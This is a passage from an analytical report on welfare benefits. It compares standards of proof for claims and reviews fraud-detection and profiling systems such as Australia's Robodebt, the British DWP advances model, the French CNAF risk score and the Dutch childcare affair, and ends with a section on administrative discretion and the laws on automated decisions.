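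Applications fell by 3 per cent among people with the most severe, permanent conditions and by 5 per cent among people whom the system would never have accepted. They fell by 17 per cent among people accepted at once but whose condition might improve, and by 34 per cent among those who would have won only on appeal. About 34 people who would have qualified were put off for every 10 who would not. Among people who had not finished high school, 14 per cent were put off, compared with 5 per cent of college graduates.

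Crowding at the remaining offices accounted for about half of the fall in applications, and longer drives accounted for only 4 per cent. Online applications rose by 14 per cent, mostly among high school graduates, so the website replaced the lost help mainly for people who were better able to manage without help.

Closing an office removes help, which is not quite the same as demanding another document. Deshpande and Li also cite two experiments with different results. In Indonesia, making households apply in person instead of enrolling them automatically mainly discouraged richer ones. In the United States, help with applying for food assistance brought in people who were healthier and entitled to smaller amounts than existing recipients. Hassle doesn't always deter the neediest, so an agency would have to measure how its own form affects who claims the benefit it pays.

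Even once the effect is measured, whether it is acceptable depends on who counts as deserving. Using the government's standard of disability, Deshpande and Li estimate that the closures cost society 5.4 times as much as they saved, a net loss of $1.2 billion. If only the most severely disabled people count as deserving, their estimate becomes a net gain.

Many people in Europe never claim benefits they are eligible for, which researchers call non-take-up. French government statisticians have estimated that about a third of households entitled to the country's main minimum income do not claim it, and official British estimates for Pension Credit, a means-tested supplement for poor pensioners, have been similar. Some of these people don't know about the benefit, while others are ashamed to ask or think the money isn't worth the trouble. They don't appear in an agency's count of wrongful denials,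 because the agency never made a decision about them.

### Whether each tradition has its own threshold

The best available comparison gives some support, but not much, to the idea that a designer could set the threshold by country, with liberal welfare states more suspicious and social-democratic states more trusting. Cappelen, Cappelen and Tungodden (2023), in *Second-Best Fairness*, asked people in the United States and Norway to choose between two possible errors, paying a false claim or refusing a valid one. The study had 26,500 participants, according to *FAIR paper published in American Economic Review* (Folkestad, 2023), an article from the university where two of the three researchers work. In the main experiment, participants decided whether to pay a worker who had claimed compensation meant only for people who had not been offered work. The researchers varied the probability that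 the claim was false.

Most participants in both the United States and Norway worried more about wrongful denial than wrongful payment, and most felt strongly about the error they wanted to avoid. According to the trade publication HRZone, the share who worried more about wrongful payment was larger among Americans than Norwegians, and larger among right-wing participants than others.

The results of an earlier, smaller experiment can be roughly translated into thresholds. *False positives and false negatives in distributive choices* (Cappelen, Cappelen and Tungodden, 2016) had 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Norwegians divide $16 among eight online workers, some of whom had lied about completing a task. Participants could pay all eight equally, or give everything to four honest workers and nothing to the other four, some of whom might also be honest.

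The researchers classed 18.5 per cent of participants as willing to leave three honest workers unpaid to avoid paying one cheat, a threshold of at least 0.75. A much larger group would pay three cheats to avoid leaving one honest worker unpaid, a threshold of at most 0.25. The slides give this group as 68.3 per cent, probably a misprint for 63.8, since the shares would otherwise add up to more than 100. Some participants may have paid everyone simply because they liked equal shares, which would make the public look more trusting than it is.

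Americans chose to pay everyone 5 to 8 percentage points less often than Norwegians. The gap between right-wing participants and others was 10 to 12 points. A Norwegian agency that adopted "the Norwegian threshold" would overlook a disagreement among Norwegians that may be wider than the one between the two countries. In the European Social Survey, Norwegians were also more willing than Britons to take away the whole benefit of someone who refused a job, so a country can evidently favor strict conditions and still be lenient about doubt.

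The law gives a stronger reason to reject national thresholds. Britain, usually classed as a liberal welfare state, has had one of the most lenient standards of proof anywhere. If a former soldier claimed a war pension within seven years of leaving the forces, the government had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that service had not caused the disability, as a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 2003). On Schauer and Zeckhauser's figures, that means paying any claim with more than about a 5 per cent chance of being valid. After seven years, the claimant had to raise a reasonable doubt with reliable evidence, but still got the benefit of that doubt. The regulations, in *Part V Adjudication*, also allow other reliable evidence where official records from the time don't mention the event.

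Another British military scheme, for people discharged on medical grounds, used the balance of probabilities, a threshold of about 0.5. The government chose the same standard for the compensation scheme it introduced in 2005. In a parliamentary question (Hansard, 2003), Lord Morris of Manchester cited an estimate by the Royal British Legion, a veterans' charity, that the change could exclude up to 60 per cent of claimants. The Legion was campaigning for those claimants and its figure was a forecast, but it suggests that many claims may depend on the standard of proof alone.

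American veterans have a milder advantage. When the evidence for and against a claim is roughly balanced, the U.S. Code's *Title 38—Veterans' Benefits* requires officials to decide for the claimant. Veterans rank high on reciprocity, one criterion people use to judge who deserves help, which may explain why two liberal countries trust them more than other claimants.

None of this evidence covers Germany or any other conservative-corporatist country. Traditions may well differ more in how often doubt arises than in how officials resolve it. Means-tested benefits leave more facts open to doubt than other benefits do, so a country that relies on them will look more suspicious even if its threshold for stopping a payment is the same.

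### Rights and public support

Many people would object to weighing the two errors at all, because if the law grants Maria a benefit, refusing it wrongs her, and savings elsewhere don't make up for that. A similar dispute arose over criminal trials after the legal scholar John Kaplan argued in 1968 that verdicts should follow expected utility. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes on Kaplan's *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* include the natural reply that a juror's job is to find the truth.

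But the official doesn't know whether Maria has the right. An agency that never refused a valid claim would have to pay every claim that had any chance of being valid. Criminal courts accept some risk of error even when a person's liberty is at stake. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Others proposed ratios from five to one up to ninety-nine to one. A right to a benefit is a reason to make L_deny large, but the agency still needs a threshold.

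The objection is more persuasive against two uses of the formula. One is setting a separate threshold for each person. Elkan allows the cost of an error to vary from case to case, as it does with the size of a card payment. For benefits, this would mean that a claimant with some savings could have her payment stopped on weaker evidence than her poorer neighbour, because a mistake would harm her less. If the law gives both the same right, a single threshold for the whole benefit is more consistent with that right.

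The other is relying on resemblance. Schauer and Zeckhauser imagine a job applicant called Ralph Bizzle. One of the 17 teachers with that name was once convicted of molesting a child, so the chance that the applicant is the offender is about 6 per cent. They suspect an employer would hesitate to act on this, because nothing the applicant himself has done suggests guilt. A risk score can put a claimant in much the same position. A right may therefore exclude some kinds of evidence as grounds for refusal, whatever the threshold.

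Another objection is that leniency undermines the system it is meant to protect. Saunders (2015), in *Re-moralising the Welfare State*, describes his opponents as believing that a few people claiming when they should be working is "a price worth paying" for a decent system. But the number of such people may not stay fixed. The legal economist Louis Kaplow argues in *Burden of proof* that standards of proof should take account of behaviour, because wrongly clearing people weakens deterrence. In benefits, accepting claims on weak evidence could attract more invalid ones.

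Some people do make false claims when those claims can't be reliably checked. In the 2016 experiment, Cappelen and colleagues told online workers that the person awarding bonuses could not always tell who had done the task, and 47.3 per cent falsely reported doing it. When the United States extended unemployment benefits during the pandemic, it at first let applicants vouch for their own eligibility. According to HRZone, nearly $90 billion, about 10 per cent of the total, went to undeserving claimants.

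This affects the invented example, which assumed that 3 per cent of claims were invalid. If the share rose to 20 per cent, the same risk score would flag 1,600 invalid claims and 800 valid ones. Only a third of flagged claims would then be valid, and an agency with a threshold of 0.5 would switch from paying flagged claims to refusing them without changing its values. The same can happen when an agency moves a risk score from one benefit or country to another.

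It is harder to establish whether leniency reduces public support for the welfare state. Most participants in the experiments preferred to risk a wrongful payment, but judging one worker is different from reading that billions have gone missing. An agency that fears a backlash can include it in L_pay, but it should then include the loss of trust from wrongful denials and false accusations in L_deny. Harsh checks can cause scandals too, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did when it pursued people for debts they did not owe.

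## Fraud detection and profiling in the three kinds of welfare state

The fraud detection software that welfare agencies are known to have used only partly matches their countries' welfare traditions. The type of benefit and the quality of the records an agency already holds explain more of the differences. If tradition determined how agencies look for fraud, liberal countries would run the harshest checks, conservative ones would focus on contributions and family status, and Nordic ones would pay first and rarely check afterwards.

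### Robodebt and the averaged year

Australia ran Robodebt at full scale from 2016 to 2019, without any machine learning. The software compared the fortnightly earnings people had reported to Centrelink, the benefit agency, with the yearly earnings their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures did not match, the person got a letter asking for an explanation. Some people never saw the letter, and others could not find payslips from years earlier. In those cases, the software divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights in the period of employment, often the whole year, and used that average to recalculate the benefit.

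In a hypothetical case, a fruit picker earns A$2,600 a fortnight for ten fortnights and nothing for the other 16, when she claims benefit. The benefit is A$600 a fortnight, less 60 cents for each dollar of that fortnight's earnings above A$150. She earns A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

| | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefit | 0 | 1,000 |
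| Benefit due each fortnight | 600 | 600 − 0.6 × 850 = 90 |
| Benefit due over 16 fortnights | 9,600 | 1,440 |
| Benefit she received | 9,600 | 9,600 |
| Debt | 0 | 8,160 |

She reported all her income correctly, but averaging still gives her a debt of A$8,160. The law tested income fortnight by fortnight, while averaging moves wages from fortnights when she drew no benefit into fortnights when almost every dollar reduces her benefit by 60 cents. The method is reliable only for people with steady pay, which people who move on and off unemployment benefit often lack.

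Centrelink staff had previously asked employers for pay records in many such cases. Under Robodebt, former claimants had to find the records themselves, and a failure to reply was treated as proof of a debt. In November 2019 the Federal Court declared, with the government's consent, that a debt raised against Deanna Amato was invalid because averaged income could not by itself show that she owed anything. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class-action settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A Royal Commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" in 2023. It also found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful, which is relevant to whether officials, or software, should refuse unlawful instructions.

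Ministers and the agency had told critics that claimants must report their earnings accurately, that officials had long used averaging in some cases, and that everyone had a chance to correct the figures. The Commonwealth Ombudsman partly supported them in 2017, judging the debts accurate on the information the agency held. The arithmetic was correct, but the agency did not hold the fortnightly earnings it needed to calculate the debts properly.

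The scheme was still costing the government money in 2026, when SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* put the total above A$2.4 billion. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the government planned to exempt the compensation, which covers about 125,000 people, from tax and income tests. Without the exemption, a payout for a false debt could have reduced the victim's current benefit.

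### Universal Credit advances and case reviews

Britain's best-documented model is used for a much smaller decision, which is whether an employee should review a request for a benefit advance. New claimants of Universal Credit wait weeks for their first payment and can ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for an advance, which they repay later. They once had to attend a meeting to get one. *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) recounts that after applications moved online, auditors reported about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in roughly 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million. Since 2021 a machine-learning model has scored the requests and sent those with the highest risk to an employee, who approves or declines them.

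The employee also receives some low-risk requests and does not learn which ones the model picked. This is a sensible precaution, because staff who knew might just agree with the model. The fairness analysis in DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares how often the model flagged people in different groups and how often staff then declined the advance.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that the flag was correct |
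|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model flagged applicants aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, and its flags for the older group were little more than half as likely to be correct. Flags were about as accurate for non-UK nationals as for British applicants, but a non-UK national with a genuine request was more than twice as likely to be checked as a British applicant with one. People over 65 were 49 times as likely to be flagged as the comparison group, though DWP warns that they made up only 0.1 per cent of the cases.

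DWP concluded that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" for some ages and promised to retrain it, but saw minimal cause for concern about discrimination. Its strongest argument is that the model does limited harm, since half of the flagged applicants whom staff approved waited no more than a day, and the alternative might be to demand evidence from everybody. But the median does not show how long the longest waits were, and people who ask for an advance are usually short of money already. DWP could not test for race, sex or disability because too few flagged applicants had answered its equality questions. Trendall quotes Amnesty International's evidence to MPs that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

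According to DWP, the model finds fraudulent requests 2.9 times as often as random selection does. That figure doesn't show how likely a flagged applicant is to be innocent. DWP lent about £0.8 billion in advances in 2024–25 and estimated that it lost between zero and £60 million of this, at most 7.5 per cent, to fraud and error. If 7.5 per cent of requests were fraudulent, about 22 per cent of those the model flagged would be fraudulent and the rest would be genuine. This is a rough calculation, because it uses the share of money lost after checks in place of the share of requests that are fraudulent. DWP can't supply a better figure. In a letter to MPs, quoted in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), it admitted that it had no formal programme of random enquiries to measure the share of fraudulent requests.

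The same letter put the model's direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff turned down. DWP says its other controls prevent much larger losses. It has not disclosed what the model cost, so outsiders cannot judge whether the savings exceed the cost.

The treatment of ordinary claims is a larger question. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals had proved right, and how the figures differed between groups. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), said that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" and gave no figures. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing a model that picks Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all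 the decisions.

The two statements are compatible, because a Targeted Case Review is not a fraud investigation. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* describes it as a check on whether someone is getting the correct amount, too much or too little. But the review can uncover suspected fraud, so the word "directly" in DWP's answer is important. According to The Stack, a technology news site, DWP had earlier told MPs that it was working on models for undeclared partners, self-employment and capital, all of which a means test depends on.

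British fraud figures depend heavily on suspicion. According to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), DWP counts a case as fraud when a claimant gave wrong or incomplete information, or failed to report a change, and "there is a suspicion of fraudulent intent". By that definition, fraud accounted for 6.8 per cent of Universal Credit spending in 2025–26, down from 8.0 per cent. DWP also blames claimants for some errors that its own records could have prevented, such as failing to declare another benefit that DWP itself pays. The auditor has objected to this since 2018–19 and wants DWP to count such cases as official error.

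Officials can apply too low a standard of proof without software. Civil Service World's *DWP gives back thousands of pounds in wrongly-collected fraud penalties* (2026) reports that DWP withdrew almost 200 penalties issued between 2023 and 2025, citing procedural errors and "insufficient evidence".

### American food aid and the price of an error

In the United States, federal budget rules have given states a new reason to be suspicious of claimants. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps about 36 million people buy food. The federal government has always paid for the benefits, while the states decide claims. Under a law passed in 2025, most states with a payment error rate of 6 per cent or more will eventually have to pay 5, 10 or 15 per cent of the cost. A state that issues $1 billion of food aid a year could owe $50 million to $150 million.

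Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that the national error rate was 10.62 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year, and that 35 states could face a charge based on that year's figures. The rate counts both overpayments and underpayments, and most errors are unintentional.

Michigan's tool, MiCARA, combines AI with fixed rules to look for mistakes before a worker approves a case. In three months it carried out 17,500 reviews and identified $150,000 in potential errors, or less than $9 per review. A senior official called this "a massive improvement", but the state has not disclosed how often the tool flags a case that contains no mistake. Nevada spent about $1 million on software from SAS that gives potential errors a risk score. SAS says the software helped caseworkers find $130,000 a month in overpayments in its first two months, and Nevada says it has caused no wrongful denials or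 delays. West Virginia has bought the same product, and Florida has set aside $4 million for machine learning. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes such systems as untested.

All three states with tools say that their staff, not the software, decide who gets food aid. That is a reasonable safeguard against a bad flag, but it doesn't change what the state wants from the flags. The main error rate leaves out people who qualified but were refused, because a separate measure covers them. A state can therefore improve its rate by demanding so much proof that valid claims that look doubtful fail. In the earlier threshold formula, the new charge increases the harm a wrongful payment does to the state's budget but doesn't change the harm of a wrongful denial. The rate does count underpayments to accepted families, so the state's incentives don't work entirely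 against claimants.

Michigan has reason to be careful because its earlier system for unemployment benefits, MiDAS, wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud in two years. The state reviewed 22,000 of the system's fraud findings and found no fraud in 93 per cent of them.

### France's risk score and Austria's job-seeker groups

The French family-benefit agency, the CNAF, pays child benefits, housing aid and the RSA, the country's means-tested minimum income. Since about 2010 it has used a statistical model to score each household every month, from 0 to 1, on its estimated risk of being overpaid. High scores lead to checks, which may include a home visit and a review of bank accounts.

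La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group, obtained the code of older versions of the CNAF's scoring algorithm and published its analysis in 2023. Low income, unemployment, receipt of the RSA, an address in a poor district, and working while drawing the disability allowance all raised the score. The group concluded that the CNAF was singling out the poorest households. The CNAF answered that the score predicts mistakes rather than fraud, that staff carry out the checks, and that a check may also reveal that a household is owed money.

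Both accounts can be correct. RSA claimants must declare their income every three months, while a couple drawing only a flat child benefit rarely has to declare anything, so RSA claimants have more chances to make a mistake. A model trained to find mistakes will flag the people who fill in the most forms. The checks then reveal more mistakes among them, which gives the next model more evidence against the same group. The code shows which facts raised a score, but not how many high-scoring households had been paid correctly.

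Fifteen organisations, including La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty International, challenged the score before France's highest administrative court in October 2024. La Quadrature du Net (2026) announced a separate case in November 2026 against agreements that let police and benefit agencies exchange information, after finding that family-benefit checks had been made at the request of the police. Meanwhile, according to ASH's *Tour d'horizon des réformes 2025 de la Caisse nationale des allocations familiales*, the CNAF now automatically fills in the quarterly income declarations for the RSA and for a wage supplement. This removes some of the errors that the risk score was built to find.

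Austria's employment service, the AMS, wanted a model to sort job seekers by their chances of finding work, rather than to detect fraud. People with at least a 66 per cent chance of three months' work within the next seven months went into the high group. Those with less than a 25 per cent chance of six months' work within two years went into the low group, and everyone else went into the middle group. The AMS planned to concentrate its expensive training on the middle group, reasoning that the high group would manage without it and the low group would gain too little from it.

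In 2018 the AMS published one version of the model, a logistic regression, which adds up a number for each fact about a person and converts the total into a probability. Being a woman lowered the total by 0.14, being 50 or older lowered it by 0.70, and having caring duties lowered it by 0.15, but only for women. If a father had a 50 per cent chance of finding work, a mother with the same record had odds e^(−0.29), or 0.75, times as high, which is a chance of about 43 per cent.

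The Austrian model's treatment of care matches its country's welfare tradition more closely than anything in the other systems does. Conservative welfare states long assumed that wives would care for the family, and the model treated care as an obstacle to work only for women. This assumption could enter the model without anyone sharing it, because the model learned it from what had happened to Austrian job seekers. Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, defended the figures on that ground, saying they described discrimination in the labour market and did not create it. He added that counsellors could overrule the result, and that women would get more than their share of training because many fell in the middle group.

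His defence holds for women in the middle group but does little for an older woman whose score puts her in the low group. The AMS said the model was 80 to 85 per cent accurate, so it would have misjudged 15 to 20 people in every hundred. A misjudged job seeker could only have tried to persuade her counsellor. Austria's data protection authority stopped the system in August 2020 because it found no adequate legal basis for the profiling, and the national launch planned for 2021 never took place. A court lifted the ban in December 2020, but the supreme administrative court overturned that ruling in 2023 and sent the case back.

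### Denmark's registers and Sweden's risk profile

Danish authorities know a great deal about residents before anyone applies for a benefit. A personal number links records of addresses, marriages, children, jobs, income and moves into and out of the country. Udbetaling Danmark, which pays most pensions and family benefits, can combine many of these records without asking the claimant.

Amnesty International's 2024 report *Coded Injustice* describes up to 60 models that the agency and its contractor, the pension institution ATP, have used to look for fraud. One, called Really Single, estimates whether someone claiming a benefit as a single person has a partner. Its inputs include living arrangements the agency considers unusual. Another model is meant to find people who may have moved abroad, and it gives priority to those with strong ties to countries outside the European Economic Area.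 Amnesty argued that the models would tend to single out migrants and families who do not live as most Danes do.

The agency rejected that description and denied running a form of social scoring. It said that a caseworker examines a flagged case before deciding anything. It gave Amnesty redacted documents on some of the models but refused it full access to the code and data. Amnesty could therefore show that some inputs were troubling, but not how often honest migrants were flagged compared with honest Danes. The British figures, though incomplete, are more informative on that point.

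Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, used machine learning from 2013 to select claims for temporary parental benefit, which replaces lost pay when a parent stays home with a sick child. The agency normally pays for the first week without a doctor's certificate. The model scored claims to find those that might be false, and the agency sent the highest-scoring cases to investigators who could contact schools and employers.

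Journalists at Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* analysed data on about 6,000 people whom the agency had selected for investigation in 2017. They reported in 2024 that the model disproportionately flagged women, people with a foreign background, low earners and people without a degree. Sweden's inspectorate for social insurance had concluded in 2018 that the profiling did not treat people equally. The agency disputed the inspectorate's analysis and later told the journalists that its work followed Swedish law and that more openness would help people evade its checks. In 2025 it stopped using the model while the data protection authority was examining it. The authority closed the case without deciding whether the model had been lawful.

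### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Most researchers treat the Netherlands as a hybrid, and the childcare benefit at the centre of its worst welfare scandal was also a hybrid. Working parents bought childcare from private providers, and the tax authority paid the parents part of the cost in advance, based on their income. The parents, rather than the providers, had to account for the money afterwards.

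The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to pick some applications for manual review. From 2013, the model's indicators included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The data protection authority found this unlawful and discriminatory in 2020, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. The tax authority replied that it needed an applicant's nationality to check whether she lived in the country lawfully. The regulator accepted that some such check was necessary, but not that the risk model needed to use Dutch citizenship.

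The score could ruin parents only because of how officials recovered benefits. Officials read the law as requiring them to reclaim a whole year's benefit if a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share of the cost. A parent who had received €10,000 and could account for all but €200 of her own contribution therefore owed the full €10,000. Officials also refused payment plans to parents they suspected, often on thin evidence, of intent or gross negligence.

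The agency could truthfully say that the country's highest administrative court had upheld this reading for years. The court abandoned it only in October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 blamed officials, ministers, legislators and judges, and the government resigned in January 2021. Tens of thousands of families have since qualified for compensation. Here the agency singled out some families for suspicion, but the rules set the penalty, so a fairer model would have left different families with the same ruinous debts.

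### Whether Nordic agencies suspect less

The systems that looked for wrong payments had more in common than their countries did.

| System | What it checked | Fact usually in doubt | Who had to act first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Means-tested benefits | Past earnings | The claimant |
| British advances model | Means-tested benefit | Whether the request was genuine | An official |
| American SNAP tools | Means-tested food aid | Income and household | An official |
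| French risk score | Family and means-tested benefits | Income and household | An official |
| Danish models | Pensions and family benefits | Living alone, living in Denmark | An official |
| Swedish risk profile | Parental benefit tied to earnings | Whether the child was ill and the parent at home | An official |
| Dutch childcare checks | Income-related benefit | Payments to the provider | The claimant |

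Five of the seven dealt largely with benefits that depend on income. The best evidence that this matters comes from within one country, where DWP overpaid 0.2 per cent of the contributory State Pension and 8.5 per cent of Universal Credit in 2025–26, according to the National Audit Office. The same department, under the same ministers, has far more reason to doubt claims for Universal Credit than for the pension. This fits the earlier point that reliance on means tests can make a country look suspicious of claimants.

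But Denmark and Sweden turned to profiling for benefits that most residents could claim at some point in their lives, so the means test cannot be the whole explanation. Cheap information is a likely part of it. Checking a claim is worthwhile for an agency's budget if

q × R > C,

where q is the probability that the claim is wrong, R the money recovered if it is, and C the cost of the check. Suppose an agency recovers €500 from an average wrong claim. If an official has to write letters and read bank statements at a cost of €50, only claims with more than a 10 per cent chance of being wrong are worth checking. If a computer can compare registers for 50 cents, the figure drops to 0.1 per cent. With 3 per cent of claims invalid, the first agency would check a small minority and the second would check everybody. The two agencies may be equally trusting.

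The formula leaves out the burden a check places on the claimant. A register search takes none of her time and she may never hear of it, which makes it less of a nuisance than a demand for a second payslip. But she can't object to a search she doesn't know about. If C included the loss of privacy, far fewer searches would be worthwhile.

Good registers can also spare people false accusations. Robodebt relied on yearly figures because Centrelink lacked fortnightly ones, and the National Audit Office thinks better use of DWP's own data could remove many British overpayments. Records are much less help with facts that nobody registers, such as whether two adults at one address are a couple or whether a child had a fever on a given day. The Danish and Swedish agencies resorted to profiles for these facts.

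Nordic agencies probably trust claimants more when paying them and are no less willing to investigate them afterwards. A Swedish parent is paid on the basis of her own statement, and a statistical model may then refer her file to an investigator. High public trust may make this easier, since people who trust the state have less reason to object when it links their records, but none of these investigations measured that. No known Danish or Swedish model appears to have produced false debts on the scale of Robodebt or the Dutch affair.

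### What a list of scandals leaves out

This comparison covers only systems whose details have been made public. Journalists could examine the Swedish model because an inspectorate had studied it first, and La Quadrature could read the French code because it had a legal right to request it. Britain publishes its own fairness figures after years of campaigning, so its model looks worse than one whose owner publishes nothing. Germany may be missing because its agencies profile claimants less, or only because nobody has obtained the documents.

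The error figures don't measure the same thing either, so ranking the countries by them would be meaningless. A British flag counts as correct if an employee declines the advance, an American payment error may be a caseworker's honest mistake, and the Austrian accuracy rate is for predictions about jobs.

Focusing on algorithms also leaves out harsh decisions made by people. Norway's largest recent benefits scandal involved no risk score. For years its welfare agency misread European law on taking sickness benefits abroad, courts accepted the mistake, and some claimants went to prison. In most of the other cases, investigators could not say whether the model chose files less fairly than caseworkers had before it.

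To compare the countries properly, researchers would take a random sample of claims in each, have independent reviewers decide which were valid, and count how many valid claimants each agency had checked, delayed or refused. American food aid comes closest to this, because reviewers regularly re-examine a sample of cases. Even there, officials report wrongful refusals separately from the error rate that will soon determine what states have to pay.

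## Discretion: what the rules leave to judgment, and whether a machine may have it

Suppose Maria, the carer in the earlier example, misses an interview at the employment office because her father has fallen at home. The rules excuse an absence for a "good reason". If she has none, the office may cut her benefit by up to 30 per cent. The caseworker has to interpret the rules to decide whether her father's fall is a good reason. The phrase has a legal meaning, so a tribunal can rule that he got it wrong. He has discretion over the size of any cut, because 10 and 30 per cent are both lawful.

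If he misreads the calendar and penalises her for a day when she had no interview, he makes an error. He acts arbitrarily if he picks 30 per cent because he dislikes her accent. The figure is within the limit, but his reason has nothing to do with why the law gave him a choice. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act (Gesetze im Internet, 1976) forbids this by requiring officials to use their discretion for its intended purpose and within its legal limits.

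The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared discretion to the hole in a doughnut, because it exists only as a space left open by surrounding rules. In *The Model of Rules* (1967) he distinguished weak senses of discretion from a strong one. A sergeant ordered to take his five most experienced men on patrol has weak discretion, because he must obey the order but needs judgment to apply it. (Dworkin also called discretion weak when it means only that nobody can overturn the decision.) If the order is to take any five men, the sergeant has strong discretion. Others can still criticise his choice as foolish or unfair, but not as disobedient. Maria's caseworker has weak discretion in applying the phrase "good reason" and strong discretion in setting the size of the cut. The word is used here in a sense closest to the strong one.

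A law that bars software from exercising strong discretion may still let it make hard judgments. *Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026) gives the example of "prevailing public interest". Officials have no free choice in what the phrase means, since courts can review their reading of it, but the algorithms that agencies normally use cannot apply it. "Lives with a partner", the condition that decided the cleaner's claim, is similar.

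### From caseworkers to system designers

The American political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that agencies cannot remove discretion from staff who deal with the public. People's situations are too complicated for a fixed format, and officials have to observe and respond to each person. They also have more cases than they have time for, vague or conflicting goals, and supervisors who seldom see them at work. So they invent routines, such as asking fewer questions or giving the most effort to people likely to succeed, and those routines become the policy that claimants experience. Writing more rules may not help, because a manual can grow so long and contradictory that staff have to choose which parts to enforce.

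Lipsky described these offices without praising them, and later researchers have measured how caseworkers use this freedom. The Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis thought that some agencies no longer worked as he had described. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), they described three stages. In the first, officials judge each case and computers mostly store the files. In the second, the screen-level bureaucracy, officials enter facts into a program that structures the decision. In the third, the system-level bureaucracy, the software makes the decision, and the remaining staff build it, manage it or handle the public's questions and complaints. Their examples were Dutch student grants and traffic fines.

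On their account, discretion moves to the people who turn a statute into code. For example, a designer might give the employment office's online form a list of six acceptable reasons for missing an interview. The list includes illness and funerals but not a relative's fall, which is why Maria missed hers. She ticks "other", which the program treats as no reason. The designer may have thought she was only laying out a screen, but her list affects everyone who uses the form, whereas a lenient or harsh caseworker affects only the few hundred people he sees.

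In *ADM in Public Administration in Finland and Hungary*, Mäntylä, Barta and Karjalainen (2025) similarly warn that designers can build hidden discretion into a system through the rules they select and how they frame them. Somebody also has to decide which cases are routine enough to automate, and a statute's wording doesn't always make clear whether it calls for judgment.

Finland has tried to make these people answerable. Its constitution holds each official responsible for what he or she does in office, but this rule is difficult to apply when no official decided the case. The immigration service proposed making one manager liable for all automated decisions, and a parliamentary committee rejected this as artificial. Legislation passed in 2023 requires agencies to record who does which tasks in preparing, deciding on and checking the automated process. Employees who are not civil servants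 carry the same criminal liability as civil servants when they do this work.

Bovens and Zouridis's argument fits student grants better than sanctions, because a grant depends on a few facts that the state can record. The argument also needs to be extended to cover language models, because an agency that asks a model whether Maria's reason is good relies partly on choices made by the company that trained it, whose staff may never have read the benefit rules.

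### What each tradition expects of officials

The liberal tradition has often treated discretion as a danger. In 1885 the English jurist A. V. Dicey contrasted the rule of law with wide discretionary power. Poor relief gave officials plenty of that power, and in the 1960s some American caseworkers still made surprise night visits to see whether a mother on welfare had a man in the house. Lawyers such as Charles Reich argued that benefits should be legal rights, protected by clear rules and fair hearings. In 1980 Britain replaced much of the discretion in its main means-tested benefit with detailed regulations. Discretion had defenders even within this tradition, including Richard Titmuss, a leading British scholar of social policy, who argued in 1971 that a rulebook could never cover every need and that officials should keep some freedom to respond.

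Conservative-corporatist systems settle most cash claims by contribution record and leave judgment largely to trained professionals, such as the doctor who assesses incapacity or the counsellor who picks a training course. In Germany, unemployment benefit is an entitlement, while much of the help with finding work is at the agency's discretion. The social benefits procedure code (*SGB X*, as published by the Bundesagentur für Arbeit, the federal employment agency) says that written reasons for a discretionary decision "must" reveal the considerations behind it, whereas the general procedure act says only that they "should".

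In the social-democratic tradition, officials are expected to adjust help to the individual. A flat child benefit leaves them almost nothing to judge, so they exercise discretion mostly in services and last-resort assistance. Swedish law entitles people who cannot support themselves to a reasonable standard of living, and municipal social workers assess what that requires for each person so that they can meet needs a standard payment misses.

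Real systems mix these expectations, just as they mix benefits. Britain, for instance, has long given local councils discretion to top up some tenants' rent. But if the traditions determined who or what may decide a claim, liberal countries would welcome software that never departs from the rules, Germany would reserve professional judgments for people, and the Nordic countries would automate flat benefits but have people decide social assistance claims.

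### What national laws allow

European countries have needed laws on automated decisions because of the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. National law can authorise such decisions if it also protects the person's rights. Weitzenboeck (2021), in *Simplification of Administrative Procedures through Fully Automated Decision-Making*, attributes a series of amendments to Norwegian law to the need for this authorisation.

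| Law | What software may decide alone | Discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, general rule | Decisions that a specific legal provision opens to automation | Excluded |
| Germany, social benefits | Decisions that give no reason for an official to step in | Not mentioned |
| Finland | Decisions that follow from written processing rules | Excluded, unless a person has already made the judgment |
| Sweden | Administrative decisions in general | Not mentioned |
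| Britain, social security | Decisions that the law assigns to the minister | Not mentioned |
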